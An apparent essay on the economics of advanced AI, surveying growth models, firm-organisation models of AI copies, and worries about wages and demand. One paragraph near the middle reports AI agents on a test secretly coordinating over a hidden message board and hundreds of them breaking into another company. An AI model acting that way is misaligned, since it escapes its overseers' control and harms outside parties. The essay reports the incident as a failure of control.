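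The argument favours wide coverage, though, and Drexler's collection of services could in principle provide that just as well as a single system. The value of automating a task also depends on which tasks have already been automated. If house wiring takes 1 per cent of spending, automating it first adds only about 1 per cent to output. Automating it becomes enormously valuable once nearly everything else is free, but a specialised wiring robot would then be enormously valuable too. A general system has the advantage that nobody needs to know beforehand which tasks will be left over.

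The formula assumes that workers do not move between tasks. If labour were the only cost, and everyone whose task became free could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise to 1.56 times its old level at 20 per cent, 4 times at 50 per cent and 400 times at 95 per cent. Few bookkeepers could retrain as surgeons, so the true increase probably lies between these figures and the formula's.

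In a competitive market, this kind of abundance would be bad for sellers. As in Trammell's formula, the share of income paid for machine work tends to zero as that work becomes unlimited, as long as people still do some essential tasks.

There is reasonable evidence that the elasticity is below one. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for capital and labour, which they treat as an upper limit for individual tasks. They also report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though businesses now have far more computing power. Nobody has measured the elasticity in an economy where machines do most mental work, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

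### Multiplying a share by a gain

Some economists who doubt that AI will do much for growth use a simpler method, multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the cost savings there. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6 per cent of work within ten years and would save around 15 per cent of the cost of that work. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the whole decade.

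With an elasticity of 0.5, the exact gain is x ÷ (1 − x), where x is the share multiplied by the saving. The shortcut takes x itself as the gain. If x is 0.7 per cent, both methods give 0.7 per cent. If machines make 95 per cent of spending free, the shortcut gives a gain of 95 per cent, while the exact gain is 1,900 per cent. The shortcut therefore works for small changes but is useless for estimating the gain from a general superintelligence.

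The main dispute is over how much work AI will affect. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned Acemoglu's figures for this and estimated about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly ten times his result. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of systems available by early 2024, which are far weaker than current ones.

Even very large productivity gains in a small industry add little to total output. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. They also calculate the effect of making half of all labour, which accounts for a third of the economy, free and unlimited. This is a rough stand-in for everything a remote worker does at a computer. Output would rise by 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by a little under a fifth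 at 0.3. These figures exclude the effect of any new technology that free research labour would invent.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should look like if computing were about to set off explosive growth. If information can easily replace other goods, people should spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. If machines can easily replace workers, productivity growth should speed up, capital should earn a growing share of income, and information equipment should make up a growing share of that capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Where a share was rising, it was rising too slowly to bring explosive growth within a few decades.

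More recent figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, as it would have to if explosive growth were approaching, but computers' share fell.

Tests like these might give little warning. When Jones and Tonetti project historical trends forward, an economy in which machines eventually do every task looks the same for about 75 years as one in which 3 per cent of tasks always need a person. After that, growth explodes in the fully automated economy and becomes very slow in the other. Negative results are good evidence that growth isn't exploding yet, but they can't show what would happen if machines took over the last human task.

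### Hanson's model without a last human task

Robin Hanson worked this out decades ago. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts with an ordinary growth model that has three inputs: labour, computers and all other capital. He then lets computers do the work of people as well as help them. Growth settles at

g = (g_A + α × g_H + γ × p) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where g_A is the growth of general technology (1 per cent a year), g_H is population growth (1.5 per cent), and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. He assumes that prices halve every two years, which is about 35 per cent a year in continuous terms. The weights α, β and γ measure the importance of labour (0.25), other capital (0.5) and computers (0.02).

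Those numbers give growth of 4.3 per cent a year, close to the world economy's record when he wrote. Once machines can fill every job, labour's weight of 0.25 passes to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth rises to 45 per cent a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Nearly all of that growth comes from falling computer prices. If prices halved every ten years instead, the same formula would give growth of about 12.5 per cent. Hanson also assumes that investors can build any number of machines instantly. He calls his estimate conservative because faster growth doesn't speed up technology in his main model. In a variation where experience improves technology, lowering labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the growth rate never stops rising. The result is so sensitive to labour's weight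 that it is nearly worthless as a forecast, though it does show that explosive growth is possible on some assumptions.

Wages rise at first because computers make workers more productive. Later, wages fall as fast as computer prices, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs. People could still get richer if they owned a steady share of the capital.

Hanson allows for some jobs that only people can do, for example because customers want human service. If these jobs keep a weight of 0.05, wages rise with output again and the economy doubles every 27 months. These jobs slow growth so little because his model has an elasticity of one; with an elasticity of 0.5, they would eventually stop growth.

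### Restrepo's bottlenecks

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo avoids choosing an elasticity. He defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, including physical work. He assumes that every task takes a finite, though possibly huge, amount of computing, and that the world's supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

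He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming exorbitantly expensive. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and literature may be supplementary.

Machines end up doing all the bottleneck tasks, though people may work alongside them. Suppose machines do everything except repair the power grid. Machine output keeps growing while the number of repair workers doesn't, so an extra repair becomes more and more valuable. As long as the cost of having a machine do the repair is finite, the price of a repair eventually exceeds it, and machines start doing repairs too. The price of pottery may never rise enough to justify using machines, so people may continue to do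 all of that work.

After that, workers no longer limit what computing can produce. If every task is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is what one unit of computing produces. Say H is 100. If Q is also 100, workers earn half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they earn 1 per cent. Their wages are the same in both cases, because each worker still saves the same amount of computing. Output grows as fast as computing does, so labour's share tends to zero without any fall in wages.

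The limit also applies to the pay of people who do supplementary work, such as potters. If potters' pay rose above the cost of the computing that could do their work, somebody would replace them.

In Restrepo's model, total wages end up no lower than before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would not have been using them efficiently, which contradicts his assumption of competitive markets. The result covers only total wages, so a translator can lose most of her income while a plumber gains more than she lost.

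The path of wages also depends on whether computing or programs are scarce. If computing is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise. If computing is plentiful but programs are scarce, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a similar race between automation and the growth of capital, in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024).

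### What it would cost to replace a person

Restrepo gives estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for the human brain's computing power, but no price for computing. Suppose a chip that does 10^15 operations a second rents for 2 dollars an hour, roughly the rental price of an Nvidia H100 in 2025. It uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

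| Brain's operations per second | Chips needed | Limit on the hourly wage | Electricity included in that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10 | 20 dollars | 0.80 dollars |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 2,000 dollars | 80 dollars |

On the lower estimate, a program as efficient as the brain would undercut most workers in rich countries, but not someone who earns two dollars an hour. On the higher estimate, it would undercut almost nobody, so companies with a working AGI could have little reason to use it for ordinary jobs. If the price of computing fell by 99 per cent, the program would undercut anyone earning more than 20 cents an hour on the lower estimate, or more than 20 dollars an hour on the higher one.

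The right figure for a particular job could be well outside this range. A pocket calculator does a clerk's sums with a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power, and an inefficient program might need far more than a brain does. Restrepo also bases the limit on the most demanding work a person can do, so someone whose old job becomes cheap to automate may have better work to move to.

In Hanson's model, the limit on wages falls towards zero in the long run, along with the price of computers. In Restrepo's model, the earnings of a unit of computing settle at a fixed level, A, and so do wages. The models differ because Hanson's machines still need other capital, such as buildings and roads, so each new machine adds less than the one before. Restrepo assumes that computing, together with the energy and equipment it controls, can produce everything, so returns never diminish. This assumption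 leads to higher long-run wages than Hanson's, but it is less plausible.

### Energy, land, experiments and law

Energy is the most obvious shortage. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average. At the efficiency of the chip in the example, all of that electricity would run 350 million brains by the lower estimate, which is about a tenth of the world's workforce. By the higher estimate, it would run only 3.5 million.

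For labour's share to drop to 1 per cent in Restrepo's formula, machines would need 99 times the computing power of all 3.5 billion workers. That is about 3.5 × 10^27 operations a second by the lower estimate, or a thousand times what such chips could do with all the world's electricity. Restrepo puts the economy's present capacity at 10^21, using an estimate from early 2023, so capacity would have to double about 22 times. He also mentions 10^54 as a possible long-run figure, but chips of this kind could manage only about 10^29 even with all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Chips will certainly get more efficient, but an economy with a labour share near zero is still distant.

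Restrepo's proof that total wages don't fall requires that people and computing be the only scarce inputs, but land is scarce too. A zone without AGI would need farmland, and would have to outbid solar farms and data centres for it. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that wages and income from land together would still rise. But that total could rise even if wages fell, which could leave people who own no land worse off.

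Physical work may be a lasting obstacle to full automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottleneck tasks to Restrepo's model. If even one of these tasks is impossible to automate, people stay in work however much computing there is. If they are possible but very expensive to automate, people can stay in work as long as the supply of computing has an upper limit. Restrepo assumes that all such tasks can be automated, and progress in robotics will eventually show whether that is true.

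The need for scientific experiments could also slow growth. In a model by Aghion and his co-authors where machines do all research, income can become infinite in a finite time, but only if new ideas don't get much harder to find. They argue that a machine may be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond". Restrepo assumes that ideas do get harder to find, and obtains steady rather than explosive growth. If β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 3.1, as Bloom and his colleagues estimated, automated research makes output grow about 1.3 times as fast as computing. In Restrepo's formula, enough computing can still replace any experiment, which looks too optimistic for slow ones such as drug trials.

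Laws can prevent a task from being automated, for example by requiring a licensed doctor to sign each prescription. If such tasks take 1 per cent of initial spending, output can rise to at most 100 times its initial level when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and about 7 times when it is 0.3. These limits would therefore matter little in the early stages, and governments could change the laws later if the lost output became obvious. Work that customers want a person to do can limit output in the same way, though Restrepo doubts that many parents would refuse a far better machine doctor for a sick child.

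*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a stronger objection, that the real bottleneck is human checking of what machines produce. Without enough checking, companies would pile up work that looks valuable but does hidden damage. Restrepo could answer that machines can learn to check work too. But a buyer who doesn't trust the machine doing the work has little reason to trust the one checking it, at least until the two have a joint record long enough to judge.

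### How fast the economy might grow

Jones and Tonetti have made the most detailed recent projections, in a preliminary draft dated March 2026. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth rises only from about 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at a steady growth rate. If every industry instead automates as fast as computer manufacturing has, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030. If machines can also eventually do everything, incomes in the equations become infinite around 2060, though some physical limit would apply first. This faster scenario already doesn't match the American economy, because it starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate.

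Their estimate of past automation is weak. They got it by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this a "heroic measurement". Their main result is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

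Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back, its "weak links". In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the Conversable Economist finds this argument persuasive. Jones adds that weak links could also make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because damage to one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

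The main dissenters expect machines to do every task soon. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mostly on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to disagreement about bottlenecks.

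| Projection | What it assumes | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues as it has since 1950 | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Every industry automates like computer manufacturing | 13% by 2040, as Bayesian Investor reports it |
| Restrepo's formula | Machines do everything, and computing grows as it did from 1980 to 2007 | 29%, or about 40% with automated research |
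| Hanson | Machines do every job, and computer prices halve every two years | 45% |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes early | At least 30% by 2040 |

The gap between the first row and the rest depends on when machines can do the last tasks and how fast companies can build more of them, and has little to do with how clever the machines are. AI research might speed this up, but it could run into shortages of its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing for experiments, computing for training and data among the possible bottlenecks. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether researchers' work can readily replace computing. One of their two methods suggests that it can, and the other suggests that it can't.

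The share formula gives a rough idea of what would have to happen for the dissenters to be right. Ten years of growth at 30 per cent would multiply output almost 14 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, machines would have to make the things that account for about 93 per cent of initial spending free and unlimited within that decade. The figure falls to about 73 per cent if labour is the only cost and every displaced worker moves smoothly into the remaining jobs. Software alone couldn't achieve this, because much of that spending goes on building, transport, food and care.

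## A model of firms that can hire copies of a machine

The growth models treat the economy as a list of tasks and leave out the companies that organise the work. A thousand brilliant workers can get very little done if they coordinate badly, and the same may be true of a thousand copies of an AI. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model an economy where people and copies of an AI form competing firms, and work out what happens as the copies get better at individual tasks or at working together. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

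### Coders, writers and coordinators

Their example economy has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 for both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which depends heavily on the lower one:

L = 2 ÷ (1/c + 1/w)

where L is competence, c is the average coding score and w is the average writing score. This is the phones-and-nursing formula again, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 for both skills, so its competence is 5.

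Everyone also has a coordination score, which is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. Output then depends on the size of the firm as well as its skills:

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

where m is the number of workers, y is their average coordination score, and φ (phi), set at 7/4, is the strength of the gains from dividing up the work. Those gains come quickly in a small firm and then level off. The last factor shrinks as the firm grows, provided y is below one, because each person has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker is highest when

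m = φ ÷ (1 − y) − 1

For coders and writers this is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1, or six workers. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, so cleverer workers make a firm more productive but don't give it a reason to grow, as workers who coordinate better would. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everybody. In this model, it's because people aren't good enough at coordinating.

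The twelve specialists make 165.3 units in two balanced firms of six, 158.9 in a single firm of twelve, and only 59.5 if the coders and writers form separate firms. With a coordinator in each balanced firm, the total rises to 182.0. The paper measures pay in multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI. Specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41, although a coordinator would earn only 0.70 alone. Anyone who stays out of these firms gets an outside option worth 0.25.

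There is some evidence that combining people with uneven skills brings a gain, which Imas and colleagues call mosaic intelligence. In an essay that accompanies the paper, they describe testing 100 people in six subjects. Doing well in one subject did little to predict scores in the others, and complementary pairs did 32 per cent better than random ones, according to Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026). In the example, a random pair of specialists is a coder and a writer six times in eleven, so balanced pairs do about 41 per cent better than random ones. If test scores are any guide to work in a company, the example slightly overstates how much human teams gain from complementary skills.

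### Deep and niche markets

Firms can sell in two markets, both of which follow

price = 0.3 × (1 − Q ÷ 200N)

where Q is total output and N is the size of the market. In the niche market N is 1, so buyers want no more than 200 units even if they are free. In the deep market N is unlimited, so buyers will take any finite quantity at a price of 0.3. Before AI arrives, fourteen people can't make enough to lower that price, and they sell everything there. But firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like. They keep adding copies until the price falls to what it costs the copies to make the product, even in the deep market.

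If AI coordination rises above one, the last factor in the output formula grows with the firm, and a bigger firm always produces more per copy. Imas and colleagues call such an AI supercooperative. Whether a giant firm is profitable then depends on how much buyers want. Suppose the AI has a coordination score of 1.6 but a competence of only 1.69, the human average. Seven copies make 190 units at a cost of 0.037 per unit, twenty make about 1,100 at 0.018, and a thousand make over 600,000 at 0.0016. A balanced human team whose members accept the outside option makes the product for 0.018 per unit. The AI firm must sell about 1,100 units before it can undercut the human team, but the niche market will never buy more than 200.

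In a market large enough for giant firms, firms first grow and then shrink as coordination improves. The table applies the model's formula to 20,000 units of output, with AI competence held at 1.69.

| AI coordination | Copies in each firm | Firms needed | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 7 | 577 | 4,042 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 76 | 2,589 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 13 | 2,193 |
| 1.05 | 1,435 | 1 | 1,435 |
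| 1.60 | 119 | 1 | 119 |

Once coordination passes one, a single firm can serve the whole market most cheaply. Each further improvement lets it make the same 20,000 units with fewer copies, and it has no reason to keep the rest because buyers don't want more units. With a supercooperative AI, firms are therefore largest just after coordination passes one. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, rival AI providers, limited capacity and long supply contracts would probably prevent one firm from serving the whole market in practice.

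### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI. Minimal AGI matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at coding and writing but coordinates no better than minimal AGI. Supercooperative AI passes the coordination threshold with ordinary task skills. Superintelligence beats everyone at both tasks and coordination, and passes the threshold.

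| | AI task skills | AI coordination | Niche output | Deep-market output, as a share of the most buyers want | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | | | 0 | almost 0 | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 65 | 33% | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 181 | 91% | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 180 | 100% | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 13 |
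| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 187 | 100% | 0.27 | 0.25 (no job) | 12 |

These are separate cases, not stages on one path. The superintelligence in the last row coordinates less well than the supercooperative AI above it.

Under minimal AGI, firms of seven AI copies enter both markets and the price falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Everyone still works in the deep market, but specialists' pay falls by 30 per cent and coordinators' by 46 per cent. About seven of the specialists join AI firms. In these firms, a coder and a writer together average 5 for each skill, compared with the AI's 1.69. After a small deduction for weaker coordination, each specialist replaces about 2.9 copies. A copy costs 1 to run, so each specialist earns 2.90, which is similar to the result of Restrepo's cap on wages.

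Supercompetent AI makes 35 units per copy, and the price falls below 0.03. Its firms still have about seven copies because the copies coordinate no better than before. The specialists now form two human teams in the niche market, while the coordinators join AI firms and earn more than the specialists. A coordinator earns 0.48, of which only about 0.08 is for coding and writing. The other 0.39 or so is for coordinating better than the AI, a skill that is worth more when the colleagues she helps are more productive.

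With supercooperative AI, one giant firm supplies the deep market at close to zero cost, although none of its copies is especially clever. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes coordination among many AGI agents as one possible route to superintelligence, much as companies achieve things that no single employee could. The niche market is too small for a giant firm. Human teams and mixed teams share it, all the specialists keep their jobs, and about half of the coordinators' work disappears.

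Under superintelligence, 3.66 copies could make everything the niche market buys, at 0.0195 a unit. But twelve specialists, if paid only the value of their outside option, could make most of it for 0.0181 a unit. Firms therefore hire all twelve, and competition raises their pay to 0.27, at which a unit costs the same whether a human or AI makes it. The specialists make 165 of the 187 units and AI makes the rest. Both coordinators are out of work. If a better AI cut the niche price by another 7 per cent, specialists would gain nothing by working rather than taking their outside option. Imas and colleagues say they describe only an economy near the threshold of superintelligence.

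Specialists' pay falls by about 94 per cent in total, but the price of the niche product falls by about as much, so a specialist can buy about 14 units of it under superintelligence, the same as before AI. The deep market's product becomes almost free. But the example includes no other goods, and a worker whose rent didn't fall with her pay would have serious trouble paying it.

The employment results depend heavily on the outside option. In the main example it is 0.25, and people keep working alongside a superintelligence because they will accept a quarter of what a copy costs to run. In a variation, Imas and colleagues raise it to 1, so that nobody works for less than the cost of a copy. They then hold the AI's task skills at 4, less than half of a specialist's best score, and improve only its coordination. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms undercut the human firms and all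 twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. In another case, where people and copies work in the same firm, the specialists lose their jobs gradually as the AI's task skills improve.

### How well agents work together now

Imas and colleagues argue that today's AI resembles a strong individual worker who is bad at teamwork. This would help explain why AI that scores well on tests has had so little effect on the wider economy. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, reports a similar pattern in One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*. Executives keep telling him about teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive while the rest of the company struggles to adjust. He calls AI "a single-player technology". His evidence is anecdotal, and the obstacle he describes is partly that human colleagues can't keep up.

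The paper's most direct evidence comes from measurements by Toby Ord. When several agents work on a problem, output grows roughly in proportion to their number raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten agents produce three to five times as much as one. The model uses this power as its coordination score, so present agents would score below even minimal AGI, which scores 0.78. But the human scores are invented, so the comparison is loose. Imas and colleagues also concede that the estimate ignores speed, and a company that needs an answer by tomorrow may be willing to pay for ten agents even if they produce only four times as much as one.

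Other evidence is more mixed. The paper cites experiments in which extra agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Uncoordinated groups multiplied errors by up to 17, compared with about 4 for groups with a central coordinator. The paper doesn't mention that Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* also reports very large gains on tasks that agents could split up and do in parallel. Drug screening and software testing are easier to divide up than planning a building, so the harm from poor coordination probably differs a lot between industries.

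The paper also reports that systems of several agents fail on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. Teamwork may not be the cause, since a single agent might have failed at the same tasks. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs almost perfectly into problems that any organisation has to solve. Human companies have found workable solutions to many of these problems, which is some reason to expect that AI firms could too, perhaps without better models. Researchers at Harvard had agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, and the agents gradually took on specialised roles, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

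Two incidents at OpenAI give conflicting evidence about the value of running many agents together. The company set 10,000 agents to work on an open mathematical problem for 88 hours, and its researcher Noam Brown said he wouldn't give their number even 10 per cent of the credit, Infobae reports. OpenAI had reason to claim more, so this is fairly good evidence that the number of agents mattered little. But in July 2026, about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, set up a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test worked and abandoned their task. It was certainly a failure of control, but it is very weak evidence that agents can't cooperate, since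 hundreds of them organised an attack that nobody had asked for.

The model implies that AI should affect pay before it affects employment or the size of firms, which Imas lists as one of the project's two main lessons. The paper reports that in the most exposed occupations, starting pay has fallen 4.2 per cent and junior employment has fallen between 7.7 and 19 per cent. These figures come from several studies, so they can't establish whether pay or employment fell first. A better test would measure how output changes with the number of identical copies while computing power per copy stays fixed, and Imas and colleagues recommend that developers of AI benchmarks start doing this.

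### New products, market power and buyers' incomes

The demand curves in the example are fixed, so AI can make the existing product cheaper but can't invent one that people want more. Buyers in the niche market can therefore gain at most 30 times a copy's running cost from AI, which is what they would gain if the product were free.

The same ceiling applies in the deep market, in proportion to its size. Minimal AGI gives buyers about 11 per cent of the greatest possible gain, supercompetent AI gives them 82 per cent, and supercooperative AI and superintelligence both give them practically 100 per cent. In a large market, a superintelligence is worth practically no more to buyers than an AI with average human skills that coordinates well enough.

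That conclusion follows from the fixed demand curve, which leaves out the inventions that Good and Bostrom expected to bring most of the benefit. A machine with task skills of 12 might design a drug that no number of copies of a machine with skills of 1.69 could design together. The model is more useful for existing products, where it shows that smarter machines may add little once production is cheap and buyers have nearly all they want.

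The calculations also assume that competition keeps profits at zero. In the model, if the giant AI firm charged too much, an outsider could offer to reorganise the whole industry on better terms, and everyone affected would accept. A real challenger would have to start small. With the supercooperative AI described above, a newcomer with twenty copies would have eleven times the unit costs of an established firm with a thousand.

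If nobody could challenge it, a giant firm with almost no costs would charge 0.15 for the product and sell half as much as buyers want. Of every 30 that buyers would have gained under competition, the firm would keep 15 as profit, buyers would get 7.5, and the other 7.5 would be lost. Superintelligence would still be worth a great deal, but mostly to its owner. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme danger, unlikely but serious, in which AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

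The zero-profit assumption applies to AI developers too, because firms in the model rent copies for exactly what the computing costs. The model therefore can't be used to estimate the revenue of a company like Google, whose profits would depend on how far above that cost it could keep its prices.

Finally, buyers' willingness to pay in the model doesn't depend on what workers earn. This is reasonable for an industry of fourteen workers, whose customers mostly work elsewhere. But if pay fell by 94 per cent in every industry, most customers would be workers whose own pay had fallen, and the demand curves would have to shift.

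## Who could afford the output when wages fall

Demand requires people who can pay, and most people get most of their money from wages. If a superintelligence drove wages down, people could lose the income they would have spent on its output. Economists have modelled two ways this could go wrong. Lower wages could reduce saving until the economy produces less than it did before the machines improved, or machines could produce plenty while firms have too few customers.

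### How better software can shrink an economy

Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs first circulated *Robots Are Us* in 2015, and a journal version by the first three appeared in October 2026. Kotlikoff explains the model without mathematics in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, where he says that one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural.

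People in the model work when young, live off their savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. The young can either write code or do work that code can't do (Kotlikoff's example is the priesthood). Firms make goods from code and physical capital, such as machines and buildings. When code becomes more durable, coders are at first more valuable, because each program will earn money for longer. Wages rise, the young save more, and the economy booms. But as old code accumulates, new coders have to compete with programs whose authors have retired or died. Wages fall, the young save less, and the next generation has less physical capital to use with its more durable code.

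If the loss of capital is large enough, the economy ends up producing less than if the code had never improved.

A simplified version, without the priests or the early rise in coders' pay, shows how this can happen. Let

output = 20 × √(capital × code)

and let half of output go to the owners of capital and half to the owners of code. Each generation writes one unit of code, capital wears out after one generation, and people save half their pay. Now let code last two generations instead of one. The amount of code doubles, but the young own only half of it. They also save only 40 per cent of their pay, because their code will go on earning for them when they are old.

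| Generation | Capital | Output | Pay of the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| First with durable code | 20 | 126 | 32 |
| Second | 13 | 101 | 25 |
| Third | 10 | 90 | 22 |
| Eventually | 8 | 80 | 20 |

Output ends a fifth lower, even though the economy has twice as much code and nobody has forgotten how to do anything.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If capital earned a third of output instead of half, output would end 15 per cent higher, although pay would still fall by 42 per cent. If the country could borrow all the capital it wanted from abroad at the old interest rate, output would double and pay would return to 50. The whole world can't borrow from abroad, so this wouldn't help if every country automated at once. If older people left enough to their children, the shortage of capital would never develop. Kotlikoff thinks this is why some economists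 are less worried than he is. Their models treat a family as a single household that lives for ever, so the people who gain from automation share the gains with descendants who lose from it.

He says there is hardly any evidence that people in rich countries care this much about later generations, and cites the public debts and environmental damage they are leaving behind. That seems too strong, since many parents pay for their children's education and leave them houses. But most large inheritances go to people who are already well off, so they do little for a young worker whose parents rent.

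Using a related model, *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that more productive robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when people save little, when buyers readily switch to goods that robots can make, and when workers depend heavily on traditional capital. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robot productivity make people poorer in the long run, while large ones make them richer. This is mildly reassuring about superintelligence, which would be a very large improvement, but less so about the modest systems that might come before it.

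*Robots Are Us* models an economy in which all output is sold. The economy still ends up poorer because it has too little capital, but Kotlikoff says that, except in extreme cases, it settles at a lower level rather than collapsing.

### Firms that lay off their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) states most clearly the fear that an automated economy will run out of customers. It describes an industry whose workers spend part of their pay on the industry's products. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

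Suppose a worker earns 100 and a machine can do her job for 30, so replacing her saves the firm 70. She recovers 30 of her lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves her 70 worse off. She would have spent half of that 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If seven firms share those sales equally, her old employer loses only 5. Automating a job also has an installation cost, which rises evenly from zero for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost reaches 65, which is the 70 it saves minus the 5 it loses in sales, so it replaces 65 per cent of its workers. If the firms decided together, they would count the full 35 in lost sales and stop at 35 per cent.

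Automation then raises profits by 1.6 for every worker the firm started with, when it could have raised them by 6.1. Workers also lose more pay than they would have under the joint decision. No firm can fix this by automating less on its own, because it would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. More rivals make the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage it causes.

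In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the industry makes the same quantity of goods however many workers it lays off, and the price falls until buyers take all of them. Firms lose revenue, but the model never reaches the "boundless productivity and zero demand" that the paper's introduction warns of. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let machines produce more than people, they acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices.

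The lost sales also depend on where the savings go. In the main version of the model, neither the owners nor the companies that supply the machines spend any of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later allow owners to spend some of theirs there. In the example above, the problem disappears if owners spend half of the savings on the industry's products, the same share that workers spend of their wages. So the example describes spending shifting away from one industry and doesn't establish that total spending falls. They reply that layoffs would reduce spending in every industry at once. Layoffs would reduce workers' spending in this way, but owners could also spend the savings in every industry.

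*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) concludes, more drastically, that profits fall to zero as machines replace the last workers. The model follows Marx in assuming that only human labour creates new value. By this definition, a bakery without employees would create no value even if it fed a city. The fall in profits therefore follows from the definition and doesn't show whether anyone could afford what the machines produce.

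### Three replies, and when they fail

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say gave the oldest reply to the fear of too few customers when he argued in 1803 that supply creates its own demand. When a firm sells something, the whole price becomes someone's income, as wages, profit, rent or payments to suppliers, who divide their receipts in the same way. If machines double output from 100 to 200 while wages fall from 60 to 20, owners' income rises from 40 to 180, so the economy as a whole still has enough income to buy everything it makes.

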